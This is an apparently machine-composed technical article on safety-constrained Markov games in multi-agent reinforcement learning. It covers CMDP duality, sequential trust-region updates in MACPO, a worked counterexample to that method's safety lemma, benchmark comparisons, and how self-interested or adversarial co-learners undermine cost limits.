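# Constrained Markov games with independent and non-cooperative learners

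## Markov games with safety constraints and three kinds of co-learner

A constrained Markov game is a model in which several agents act in a shared environment, each pursuing a reward, while certain expected costs must stay below set limits. The agents might be cars at an intersection, transmitters on a radio channel or robots in a warehouse, and the costs might be collisions, power use or damage. Researchers use the model in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error alongside one another. The model lets a designer state safety requirements explicitly, such as how many collisions are acceptable, instead of having to guess the right size for a collision penalty in the reward.

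Safety limits are easiest to keep when the agents form a team with one common reward. Cars with different owners instead learn separately, usually without seeing what the others have learned, so a limit that held one day may fail the next because another car changed its driving. How well the limits hold in such settings depends on what they cover, what the agents are rewarded for and what they can observe.

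### One agent and one limit

The single-agent version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the common way to model safe learning. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition rule P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The starting state comes from a distribution μ. Each action brings a reward r(s,a) and a cost c(s,a), and a threshold α caps the cost. A policy π gives a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. With a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later steps count for less, the expected totals are

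R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] and C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ],

and the problem is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ α. Conventions vary. Some authors fix a number of steps instead of discounting, and some keep a desirable quantity above a threshold instead of keeping a cost below one. Nothing important changes.

For example, a driver at a junction where the cross street is always busy can go or wait. Going earns 1 and causes one collision, while waiting earns nothing and causes none. If the limit on expected collisions is 0.1, the best policy is to go with probability 0.1, and no deterministic policy within the limit does as well. An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the optimal policy of a CMDP is in general random.

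R is awkward to optimise as a function of the policy because averaging two policies does not average their rewards or their costs. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if it presses two buttons in turn. Always pressing gives a reward of 1 and never pressing gives 0, but pressing each button with probability 1/2 gives an expected reward of 1/4, not 1/2, because the two probabilities multiply.

The remedy is a change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the agent visits each state and takes each action there:

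ρ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Reward and cost are now plain weighted sums, R = Σ r(s,a) ρ(s,a) and C = Σ c(s,a) ρ(s,a). Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, but the requirement is linear too. Visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σₐ ρ(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a), for every state s′,

where the sum on the right runs over all s and a. (With a fixed number of steps the same accounting holds step by step, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the equations.) So the CMDP is a linear programme: a linear objective, with linear constraints, over ρ ≥ 0. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write out this programme and the formula that turns its solution back into a policy, π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′). In states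 the agent never reaches, any choice will do.

In the button example, mixing the occupancy measures equally is equivalent to tossing a coin once at the start to choose between "always press" and "never press". Half the runs reach the second button, and all of those runs press it, so the formula returns a policy that presses the first button with probability one half and the second with certainty. Its expected return is one half, the same as the mixture's.

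This linearity is also why prices work for one agent. A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of cost, and it turns the constrained problem into the unconstrained one of maximising

L(π,λ) = R(π) + λ(α − C(π)).

For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L is at least the constrained optimum, because the added term never lowers the value of a policy that meets the limit. Strong duality means that the two are equal at the best multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for CMDPs, and the proof is short. Let F(α) be the best achievable reward when the limit is α. Mixing the best occupancy measures for two limits gives an occupancy measure that meets the weighted average of the limits and earns the same weighted average of the rewards, so F is concave. If α is an interior point, some straight line therefore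 touches F at α and lies nowhere below it. Let λ\* be its slope. A policy π with cost C earns at most F(C), which is at most F(α) + λ\*(C − α). Rearranging gives L(π,λ\*) ≤ F(α) for every π, so the maximum of L at λ\* equals the constrained optimum.

The one extra assumption is the Slater condition, that some policy satisfies the limit strictly, which places α in the interior of the curve. The condition also bounds the multiplier λ\*. If a policy π′ stays ξ below the limit, the inequality just derived gives λ\* ≤ (F(α) − R(π′))/ξ. When states and actions are finite, one can apply linear-programming duality directly to the set of occupancy measures instead of using the curve, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) does.

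Even so, the right Lagrange multiplier does not alone determine the right policy. For the driver on the busy street, the right multiplier is 1, which makes going and waiting equally good. A method that alternately adjusts the policy and the multiplier can flip between "always go" and "never go" and be right only on average. Lu and colleagues observe that the standard guarantees for such methods cover a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training, any one of which may badly break the limit.

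### Several agents

A constrained Markov game has n agents, and in each state they choose their actions at the same time. In symbols it is a tuple

G = (S, {Aᵢ}, P, {rᵢ}, {(cⱼ, αⱼ)}, μ, γ),

where Aᵢ is the action set of agent i, rᵢ is its reward function, and each cost function cⱼ comes with a threshold αⱼ. The rewards, the costs and the transitions P(s′|s,a) all depend on the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) contains one policy per agent, and each agent randomises independently given the state, so the probability of a joint action is the product π₁(a₁|s) × … × πₙ(aₙ|s). Writing Rᵢ(π) and Cⱼ(π) for the expected totals, a joint policy is feasible if Cⱼ(π) ≤ αⱼ for every j. It is common to write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i.

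If all the rewards coincide, the game is fully cooperative. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) treats the simplest such case, with one shared reward, one shared cost and one budget for the whole team. If the rewards differ, there may be no joint policy that is best for every agent. The usual target is then a constrained Nash equilibrium, a feasible joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while keeping the joint policy feasible.

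The product form separates the game from one large CMDP. A central planner who chose distributions over joint actions could use a correlated policy, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light lets one car go exactly when the other waits. Agents that randomise separately cannot reproduce this, so the linear programme no longer describes their options. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong duality can then fail.

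### What a limit covers

Some constraints concern only what one agent does. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) gives the example of a wireless network whose transmitters jointly maximise throughput while each keeps to its own transmission budget. If the cost depends only on the agent's own transmissions, and the other agents don't affect when it needs to transmit, the agent can stay within its budget on its own.

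The value of a coupled constraint, by contrast, depends on what several agents do together. Alatur and colleagues give the example of an intersection, where a car's action may or may not cause a collision, depending on what the other cars do.

This distinction is separate from the question of whether a limit belongs to one agent or to all of them. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* studies constraints that its abstract describes as local but coupled. Each constraint belongs to a single agent, but its value depends on the other agents' actions and the shared state. A robot's battery budget is an example if other robots keep blocking the corridor. A limit can also be shared, as in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) and similar work, where every player faces the same constraint. For safety, coupling matters more than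 ownership, because an agent may be fully responsible for a limit that it cannot keep by itself.

A safety limit can apply on average or to every run. The condition C(π) ≤ α limits only the expected cost. In a grid-world experiment by Alatur and colleagues, two agents had to keep their expected number of collisions to at most 0.1, and they learned policies that satisfy this constraint but still lead to one collision in a tenth of runs. If costs are non-negative, the constraint also limits how often high costs occur, because the probability that a run's total cost reaches b > 0 is at most α/b. With α = 0.1, the probability of reaching a cost of 1 is at most 0.1, and the probability of reaching 10 is at most 0.01.

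McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the stricter anytime constraint, which requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every moment with probability 1. Their motivating example is a car's fuel tank, since a car that runs out of fuel stops even if its expected fuel use is within the tank's capacity. They prove that policies that meet an expected limit can violate an anytime limit by an arbitrary amount. Probabilistic constraints fall between expected and anytime constraints, and require the total cost to stay within budget with at least a stated probability.

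Under the stricter guarantee, a good policy must take into account the cost accumulated so far, whereas under an expected limit it needs only the current state. Finding an optimal policy also becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives each player in a game a budget and shows that even finding a feasible joint policy is NP-hard, including in two-player zero-sum games. Which actions are safe for one player depends on what the others choose. Most work on learning in constrained games uses expected limits, so its guarantees limit cost only on average.

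### Why a learning neighbour moves the ground

Suppose every agent except i keeps its policy fixed. Agent i then faces an ordinary CMDP in which the others have become part of the environment. Its expected cost for taking action aᵢ in state s is an average over what the others might do,

c̃(s,aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) c(s,(aᵢ,a₋ᵢ)),

with the sum over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. The same averaging gives its reward and its transition probabilities. Everything known about single-agent constraints applies, including the linear programme and strong duality.

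Once the others learn, π₋ᵢ changes, and c̃ changes with it. The rules of the game stay the same, which is why *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) separates this kind of nonstationarity from the single-agent kind, where the environment itself drifts. The effect on the learner is much the same, since an action in a familiar state starts to produce different results. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's return can change while its own policy stays fixed. Costs can change in the same way, with worse consequences. If cross traffic becomes bolder, a car that has learned to cross safely at a steady speed can begin to exceed its collision limit without changing its behavior, so its past data no longer give a sound estimate of its present risk.

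How quickly a learner's environment changes depends on how far the other learners' policies shift at each update. A common measure of this shift is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which in a given state is Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π′(a|s) ) for policies π and π′. It is zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as their action probabilities move apart.

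### What the other agents want, and what they see

A cooperative learner updates to raise a reward that the whole team shares, and it treats the team's constraints as its own. A self-interested learner updates to raise its own reward, whether or not this raises another agent's cost. It need not be hostile. For example, a driver who learns that setting off early saves time is self-interested, even if this makes things worse for cars on the cross street. An adversarial learner may choose its updates to make another agent violate its constraint. Few real neighbours behave this way, but the case is worth studying because a guarantee that holds against an adversarial learner also holds against a selfish, careless or broken one. Such guarantees are hard to obtain even without safety constraints. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*,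 cite computational and statistical barriers to learning against adversarial opponents.

A self-interested agent may or may not respect a shared constraint, but much of the theory assumes that it does. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) uses an equilibrium definition in which an agent may look for a better policy only among those that keep the joint policy feasible. This is a strong assumption about behaviour when violating the constraint harms someone else.

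The word "independent" describes what a learner observes, not its goals. In the protocol of Jordan and colleagues, each agent observes the shared state and its own actions, rewards and costs, but not the policies or actions of the others. Yorulmaz and colleagues also rule out communication and shared random signals. Servers that balance load for one company share a goal but can learn independently to reduce communication. Self-interested agents can be well coordinated, for instance by agreeing to take turns updating. Restricting information makes limits harder to keep, because an independent learner whose collisions go up cannot tell directly whether its own last update or a neighbour's was the cause.

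### The junction game

The smallest game with a coupled safety limit adds a second driver on the cross street. It has one state and one step. The drivers decide at the same moment whether to go or wait, with no signal between them. The first goes with probability p and the second with probability q. Each earns 1 for going and 0 for waiting, so their expected rewards are p and q. If both go, they collide, which incurs a safety cost of 1. This cost is not subtracted from either driver's reward, so only the safety limit restricts collisions. Because the drivers randomise independently, the probability of a collision is pq, and the constraint is pq ≤ 0.1.

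## How cooperating agents stay within their limits by updating in sequence

Suppose both drivers in the junction game go with probability 0.3. The chance of a collision is then 0.09, which is under the limit of 0.1. Either driver could safely move to 0.33 alone, since 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.099. But if both do so at once, the chance of a collision becomes 0.1089, which is over the limit. Taking turns avoids this, because once one driver has moved to 0.33, the other can work out that it must stay at or below 0.303.

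*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO, a learning algorithm built on this idea. It combines two earlier methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and HATRPO. CPO aims to keep a single agent within a cost limit while it learns. In HATRPO, cooperating agents update one after another so that their shared reward never falls. The paper's main theorem states that, under an idealised version of MACPO, the reward never falls from one iteration to the next and every joint policy along the way satisfies every constraint. This guarantee is much stronger than safety at the end of training or on average over it. The proof that the reward never falls is sound as long as the constraints hold, but the proof of safety in the preprint contains an error.

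### One reward, separate costs

All agents receive the same reward r(s,a), but each agent i has its own cost cᵢ(s,aᵢ) and limit αᵢ. (The paper allows several costs per agent, which changes only the notation.) An agent's cost depends directly on the state and its own action, so other agents can affect it only by changing which states come next. Gu and colleagues consider this realistic. A car that runs a red light may not endanger anyone immediately, but the traffic it holds up can create hazards soon afterwards.

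The junction game fits only with one extra step, because a collision depends on both cars' actions. If both cars go, the next state is a collision, and a car in that state incurs a cost of 1.

### Dividing the credit

When agents update in turn, each needs to know the value of its own change given the changes already made. Let Q(s,a) be the expected total reward when the agents take the joint action a in state s and follow the joint policy π afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected total reward when they follow π from s onwards. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better it is to take a in s than to follow π there. The value of only some agents' actions is the average of Q over the actions the other agents would take under π.

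For agents numbered in the order in which they update, the advantage of a joint action splits into a sum:

A(s,a) = A₁(s,a₁) + A₂(s,a₁,a₂) + … + Aₙ(s,a₁,…,aₙ).

The term for agent h is the gain from its action when the agents before it have already chosen theirs and the agents after it still follow their old policies. In the one-line proof, each term is a difference between two successive averages of Q, so the intermediate averages cancel in the sum. The proof needs no assumption about the form of the reward.

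Conditioning on the earlier agents can change which action is best for an agent. Suppose two cars share a reward of 1 if exactly one of them crosses and 0 otherwise, and both currently wait. Judged separately, each would gain 1 by crossing, but if both cross, the reward is still 0. In sequence, the first car has an advantage of 1 for crossing, and the second, given that the first now crosses, has an advantage of −1. The two advantages sum to 0, which matches the change in reward if both cross. Because its advantage is negative, the second car keeps waiting.

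### Why the reward never falls

Advantages under the old policy don't give the exact gain from a new one, because a new policy also changes which states the agents visit. Trust-region methods deal with this by estimating the gain on the old policy's states and subtracting a penalty for moving far. Let Dₕ be the largest KL divergence, over all states, between agent h's old and new policies. When its turn comes, agent h chooses the new policy that maximises

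E[ Aₕ(s,a₁,…,aₕ) ] − ν Dₕ, with ν = 4γ max|A(s,a)| / (1−γ)².

The expectation weights each state by its discounted visits under the old joint policy. The earlier agents' actions come from their new policies, and aₕ comes from the policy under consideration.

An agent that keeps its old policy scores zero, so if the old policy is always an option, the agent's best available policy scores at least zero. The sum of the agents' scores is a lower bound on the change in the shared reward, so the reward cannot fall. This bound follows from a theorem in the trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) paper (Schulman et al., 2015) and from the fact that the KL divergence between two joint policies is the sum of the agents' individual divergences.

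### The surrogate cost

Costs need an upper bound instead of a lower one. Let Bᵢ(s,aᵢ) be agent i's cost advantage, the expected total cost to agent i when it takes aᵢ in state s, minus its expected total cost from s. In both totals the other agents act according to their old policies. The surrogate cost of a new policy π′ᵢ is

Δᵢ(π′ᵢ) = E[ Bᵢ(s,aᵢ) ],

with states weighted as before and aᵢ drawn from π′ᵢ. It estimates how much agent i's own change adds to its cost. Lemma 4.3 of the paper then bounds the cost after all the agents have changed:

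Cᵢ(π′) ≤ Cᵢ(π) + Δᵢ(π′ᵢ) + νᵢ (D₁ + … + Dₙ), with νᵢ = 4γ max|Bᵢ(s,aᵢ)| / (1−γ)².

The other agents' new policies enter only through the distances D, so, as Gu and colleagues point out, when all the changes are small, each agent can look for a better policy by considering only its own surrogate reward and surrogate costs.

### Spending the slack

Agent i stays within its limit as long as its slack, the gap between that limit and the lemma's upper bound on its cost, doesn't fall below zero. Every agent's policy update uses up some of that slack, at a rate of νᵢ per unit of KL divergence, and agent i's own update also changes it through Δᵢ.

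An agent whose turn has come chooses from a safe set of policies that meet two conditions. The first protects the agent itself: its bounded cost, including the distances that earlier agents have already moved, must stay within its own limit. (The preprint's pseudocode weights those distances by the earlier agents' coefficients, but the lemma and the proof call for agent i's own.) The other condition protects everyone else by capping how far the agent may move. Remark B.1 of the paper sets this cap, the permitted radius, at

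δᵢ = the smallest value, over the other agents k, of (slack of agent k) / νₖ,

where the slack of agent k is αₖ − Cₖ(π) − Δₖ(π′ₖ) − νₖ × (the total distance that agents have moved so far). For an agent that has not yet moved, Δₖ is zero.

In an example with three agents, only agent 1 has a limit, and the order for this iteration is 2, 1, 3. Agent 1's limit is 1 and its present cost is 0.9, so the slack is 0.1. With ν₁ = 10, agent 2 may move up to 0.1/10 = 0.01. It moves 0.006, which uses 0.06 of the slack and leaves 0.04. Agent 1 then moves 0.001 towards safer behaviour, which uses 0.01 of the slack but lowers its surrogate cost by 0.02. The slack rises to 0.05, so agent 3 may move up to 0.005. If agent 2 had moved the full 0.01, agent 3 could have moved only as far as agent 1's improvement allowed. The algorithm draws a new random order at every iteration, so no agent always goes first.

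Theorem 4.4 follows if the lemma is right. The initial joint policy must be feasible, because otherwise the first radius may be negative. After that, each update keeps the bound on every agent's cost within its limit, and once the last agent has updated, the bound applies to the whole new joint policy. Each agent's old policy is always in its safe set, a condition used in the reward argument.

### A case in which the lemma fails

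The surrogate uses agent i's own-action advantage, which averages over the other agents' previous policies. If another agent changes its policy, this average is out of date, and Δᵢ contains no term for the difference.

A small game has two agents and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first state, agent 2 chooses whether to push agent 1. If it does, agent 1 spends one step in a hazard, where it incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does, and then the game ends. Without a push, the game ends immediately. Agent 1 also chooses in the first state between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 0.02, picking each with probability 1/2. If agent 2 pushes with probability 0.50, agent 1's expected cost is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.46. Agent 1's own choice changes this by only 0.01 in either direction, so its largest own-action advantage is 0.01.

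Now agent 2 raises its probability of pushing to 0.55, and agent 1 changes nothing. Agent 1's cost rises by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. According to Lemma 4.3 it cannot rise that much. The surrogate Δ₁ is zero, because agent 1 has not changed. The coefficient is

ν₁ = 4 × 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.1² = 3.6,

and agent 2's distance is 0.5 log(0.50/0.55) + 0.5 log(0.50/0.45) ≈ 0.005025. Their product is about 0.018, so the true increase is two and a half times the supposed maximum. If agent 1's two actions cost the same, the case is starker still. The own-action advantage and ν₁ are then both zero, and the lemma implies that agent 2 cannot raise agent 1's cost at all.

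Smaller steps make the problem worse here, although trust-region methods are usually safe when steps are small enough. If agent 2 raises its probability by ε, the true cost rises by 0.9ε. The KL divergence is about 2ε², so the allowance is about 7.2ε², which shrinks faster than the cost increase as ε gets smaller. Below a step of about 0.12 the allowance is too small, and the ratio of the cost increase to the allowance grows as the step shrinks. At ε = 0.01 the cost rises by 0.009 and the allowance is 0.00072, too small by a factor of 12.5. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 in five such steps still adds 0.045 to the cost, but the five allowances sum to only about 0.0036.

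The error is in the paper's appendix, which applies the TRPO bound to the joint policies. That bound requires the advantage of the joint action, Bᵢ(s,a), which depends on agent 2's action as well as agent 1's. The appendix instead uses the own-action advantage, Bᵢ(s,aᵢ), in both the surrogate and the coefficient. This substitution is harmless if only agent i changes its policy, because agent i then faces an ordinary CMDP, which CPO handles. It is also harmless if no agent can influence another's later states, but then, given the form of the costs, the agents' constraints are not coupled.

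Theorem 4.4 fails along with the lemma. In the same game, let the agents share a reward of 1 whenever agent 2 pushes, and set agent 1's limit at 0.461, just above its cost of 0.46. Agent 1 cannot affect the reward, so it keeps its policy. The penalty in agent 2's objective limits its step to about 0.0014, well below the 0.012 or so that Remark B.1 would permit. Agent 1's cost still rises by 0.00125 to 0.46125, above the limit. The overshoot is tiny because the theoretical steps are tiny, but the theorem rules out any overshoot. The overshoot also undermines the reward argument, because at the next iteration the current policy lies outside its own safe set, and an agent is no longer guaranteed a score of zero by keeping its current policy.

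### What a repair would take

The bound holds when the surrogate uses the joint-action advantage, but it is very loose. In the hazard game, the surrogate becomes 0.045, exactly the true increase, because it now includes the effect of agent 2's change. The largest joint-action advantage is 0.46, which raises the coefficient to 165.6 and adds another 0.83 to the allowance. Correcting only the coefficient would not be enough, because a quadratic allowance is smaller than a linear effect when the step is small enough. In this game, the bound would then fail for steps below about 0.0027.

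The corrected surrogate can still be split across agents, because the decomposition of the reward advantage works for any quantity that depends on the joint action, including agent i's cost. Each agent that updates would then have to check its direct effect on every other agent's cost and count that effect against the other agent's slack. With n agents and one limit each, this requires about n² surrogate costs instead of n. It also gives up the convenience that Gu and colleagues emphasised, because agent 2 can no longer protect agent 1 merely by moving slowly. Agent 2 has to know, or estimate, what its pushing does to agent 1.

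Later publications largely take the original guarantee as given. Gu and colleagues published a journal version in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites that version and derives the same kind of inequality, with the own-action advantage in the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues write that their inequality differs from the journal article's Lemma 2 only in the order of the two policies in the KL term, which suggests that the journal article kept the own-action form. They also use a sharper inequality between distances, which halves the coefficient. In the hazard game, this reduces the allowance to about 0.009, a fifth of the true increase.

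*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) still summarises MACPO as ensuring both improvement in team reward and satisfaction of the safety constraints. It reports a similar guarantee for a scalable variant by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Zhang and colleagues argue that most safe multi-agent methods need a global state, which becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Their agents update in sequence using truncated advantage functions, which leave out part of the global information, and the theory combines trust-region bounds with bounds on what the truncation loses. This problem is different from the missing effect of a neighbour's change but related to it, because an agent that ignores distant agents must also bound how much their changes can harm it. On simulated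 robots, Zhang and colleagues find that performance improves considerably once their truncation parameter reaches 3, and can then approach or exceed that of MAPPO-Lagrangian, a simpler relative of MACPO.

### From the theorem to a neural network

The idealised procedure requires computing the largest KL divergence over all states, which is intractable when there are too many states to list. The practical MACPO algorithm instead uses the average KL divergence over sampled states, and gives every agent the same fixed threshold for it.

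Besides changing the measure of distance, this replacement removes the terms νᵢDᵢ and the radius computed in Remark B.1 from the other agents' slack. In the practical problem, each agent checks only that its present cost plus its own surrogate stays within its own limit. Only the fixed threshold protects a neighbour's limit, and it does not shrink when the neighbour is close to that limit. In the hazard game, practical MACPO would let agent 2 keep increasing how often it pushes, one threshold-sized step at a time, even if agent 1 had no slack left.

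An algorithm that kept to the theoretical radius would barely move, and the experiments allowed much larger updates. With their discount of 0.99, the factor 4γ/(1−γ)² is 39,600. The thresholds on update size were 0.0065 for the simulated walking robots and 0.001 for the robot arms. Under Lemma 4.3, a single update of 0.0065 would use up about 257 units of slack for every unit in the largest cost advantage, and the cost limits on the main walking tasks were between 0.2 and 5.

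Each agent's policy is a neural network, and MACPO simplifies the agent's problem further by approximating the reward and cost with linear functions and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It solves this approximate problem, then shortens the proposed step as needed until the reward improves on the sampled data and the constraints are met. If the approximate problem has no feasible solution, MACPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward. The agents don't need to collect new data between turns, because each later agent accounts for the earlier agents' updates by reweighting the old data by the ratio of those agents' new action probabilities to their old ones. The algorithm applies this weighting to the reward but not to the costs.

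MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, avoids the computationally demanding second-order calculations. It adds constraints to MAPPO, a standard algorithm for cooperative agents that limits how much a single update can change the probability of an action. Each agent subtracts its cost advantages, multiplied by Lagrange multipliers, from the shared reward advantage, and alternates a few gradient steps on the policy with steps on the multipliers. The pseudocode resets the multipliers to zero at the start of each agent's turn. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody knows whether this method has any worst-case guarantee on constraint violation, and they found that its performance is sensitive to the initial multiplier values. They also report that MACPO's updates often become infeasible, and that the resulting recovery steps waste samples.

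*SafeDiSTL*, the 2026 work on one shared budget for a team, makes a similar distinction between theory and practice. It says the bounds hold for the theoretical sequential procedure under the stated assumptions, but sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches leave the neural-network version without a guarantee for every run. It also says that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not inherit the theoretical procedure's guarantees. The hazard game shows a more basic problem, which is that the theoretical procedure can break a limit even with exact calculations and no sampling error.

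### The experiments

Gu and colleagues created two sets of tasks because no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning existed. In one set, each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated walking robot. The ant-shaped robots walk along a corridor and incur a cost of 1 at each time step when they are within 1.8 metres of a wall or have fallen over. The HalfCheetah robots incur a cost when they are less than 9 metres from a moving bomb. In the other set, agents share control of robot arms that must, for example, fit a peg into a hole without touching unsafe areas.

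The experiments compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three algorithms that ignore costs (MAPPO, HAPPO and IPPO), using five random seeds for each of the two constrained algorithms. The cost limits were 0.2 for the Ant tasks, 1 for the longer ManyAgent Ant, 5 for HalfCheetah and 30 for the peg task. Both constrained algorithms started from unsafe policies but quickly brought their costs close to zero and then stayed within the limits, which the other three largely violated. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward, though neither earned more than HAPPO on any task.

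These results were an advance in 2021, but they provide little evidence about Theorem 4.4. The runs began from unsafe policies, which the theorem does not cover, and used steps far larger than the theory allows. The tasks also avoid the situation in which the lemma fails worst. The cost depends on where the robot's torso ends up, so all of a robot's agents incur costs from the same events. An agent that pushes the torso towards the wall therefore raises its own cost as well as its partners', and its surrogate cost reflects the increase. In the hazard game, agent 2's surrogate cost gives no such signal because only agent 1 incurs a cost. No run included an agent with a different goal or an attack on the trained policies.

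Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on similar tasks, again with five seeds, but with looser limits of 25 to 50 on the walking robots. All the constrained methods kept their costs within these limits. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which computes its updates without MACPO's second-order approximations, earned the most reward overall. MACPO performed worse when six agents controlled the ManyAgent Ant than when two or three did, and they suggest that its calculations become harder as agents are added.

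*SafeDiSTL* reports less favourable results on tasks where the whole team shares one constraint. In the transport task, three agents push a package around obstacles without letting it touch them. In the navigation task, four agents pass through narrow gaps while staying close enough to communicate. In the traffic task, six regions send vehicles through a central area that must not become overcrowded. Each method was trained with six seeds. The table gives mean results, and the transport figures are for a single obstacle.

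| Method | Transport: no violation | Transport: no violation and goal reached | Navigation: no violation | Navigation: no violation and goal reached | Traffic: trips completed, relative to MAPPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAPPO (ignores costs) | 10.4% | 8.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 100% |
| MACPO | 9.1% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 4.4% | 47.6% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.4% | 7.0% | 56.6% | 32.8% | 42.5% |
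| SafeDiSTL | 82.0% | 35.6% | 54.7% | 43.9% | 71.4% |

In transport, MACPO never delivered the package, and it avoided contact slightly less often than the algorithm that ignores costs. In traffic, it kept the centre below its limit throughout but completed fewer than half as many trips as MAPPO. These results warrant some caution because the SafeDiSTL team ran the baselines itself, and because the percentages count episodes with no violations, whereas MACPO aims only to keep an expected cost within a budget.

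*SafeDiSTL*'s explanation is that MAPPO-Lagrangian doesn't account for which agents are responsible for a violation. When a shared package hits an obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian sends the same cost signal to all three agents, including those whose pushing didn't contribute to the collision. SafeDiSTL instead uses a differentiable simulator to measure how strongly each agent's actions influenced the violation, and divides the cost accordingly. With the cost split equally and the rest of the method unchanged, the team still avoided contact in 74.4% of single-obstacle episodes but delivered the package safely in only 0.2%.

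## What the cooperative bound says when one agent does not follow the procedure

In the MACPO experiments, every agent ran the same algorithm and earned the same reward. Cars built by different companies would run different algorithms and earn different rewards. Suppose one agent, the outsider, learns in its own way while all the others follow the sequential procedure. The outsider may be self-interested or adversarial.

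Lemma 4.3 can fail even when every agent follows the procedure, because its surrogate omits the effect of one agent's change on another agent's cost. To isolate the effect of an agent that does not follow the procedure, we assume a corrected version that has each agent account for this omitted effect. The guarantee still requires that the agents share a reward, stay within their radii, disclose certain numbers to one another, update in an agreed order and start from a feasible joint policy.

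### What depends on the shared reward

The shared reward matters only for the claim that reward never falls. The proof adds up the agents' separate gains, and the total is a gain for everyone because there is only one reward. With separate rewards, each agent can improve its own reward in turn, yet all can end up worse off. Suppose two drivers meet at a single-lane bridge, and each earns 1 only if it goes while the other waits. If both go with probability 0.5, each expects 0.25. The first driver moves to 0.6, which raises its own reward to 0.30 and lowers the other's to 0.20. The second then moves to 0.6, which raises its own reward to 0.24 but lowers the first driver's to 0.24, so both expect less than the 0.25 they started with.

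As long as each agent chooses its new policy from its safe set, the safety claim does not depend on what the agents want, so self-interest alone would not compromise safety. Even an adversarial learner confined to its safe set could only use up the slack in the constraints, leaving the other agents no room to improve.

Adversaries also differ in what they attack. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an adversary trained to lower a driving agent's reward may just make the ride slower or less comfortable, so they reward their adversary only for causing collisions.

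### A radius that nothing enforces

Each agent computes the radius and has to keep its own step within it, because nothing in the environment prevents a larger step. A self-interested learner sets its step size to suit its own learning, and an adversarial one sets it to do damage.

In the hazard game, agent 2 earns a reward of 1 for pushing agent 1, whose cost limit is 0.461. If agent 2 ignores the radius, it will learn to push every time, and agent 1's expected cost will rise to 0.01 + 0.9 = 0.91. Agent 1 can lower this by only 0.01 by switching actions, so it will still exceed its limit. An adversarial agent 2 would also push every time, though for a different reason.

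The careful driver in the junction game has a better remedy. If the other driver learns to go every time, the careful driver can meet the limit again by going with probability 0.1. But the other driver then earns 1 and the careful driver earns 0.1, whereas two drivers who split the risk equally would earn about 0.32 each. An agent that obeys the radius can therefore lose a lot of reward, which gives a self-interested agent a reason to stop following the procedure.

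Repairing the surrogate requires even more from agent 2 than taking small steps. Agent 2 would have to estimate how its pushing affects a cost that it doesn't incur and, as an independent learner, doesn't observe. It would then have to give up updates that would increase its own reward because of that estimate. Agent 1 cannot do the calculation for agent 2, because it would need to know agent 2's new policy before agent 2 starts using it.

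A similar difficulty arises for rewards. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, study cooperating agents that each consider only the change in their own policy. They split the change in an agent's state transitions into the parts caused by its own update and by the other agents' updates, and show that the second part invalidates the standard trust-region argument. Their replacement bound sums a surrogate for every agent and subtracts a penalty that depends on how far all the policies move. To keep that penalty small, they restrict every agent's update during centralised training, but an outsider does not take part in that training.

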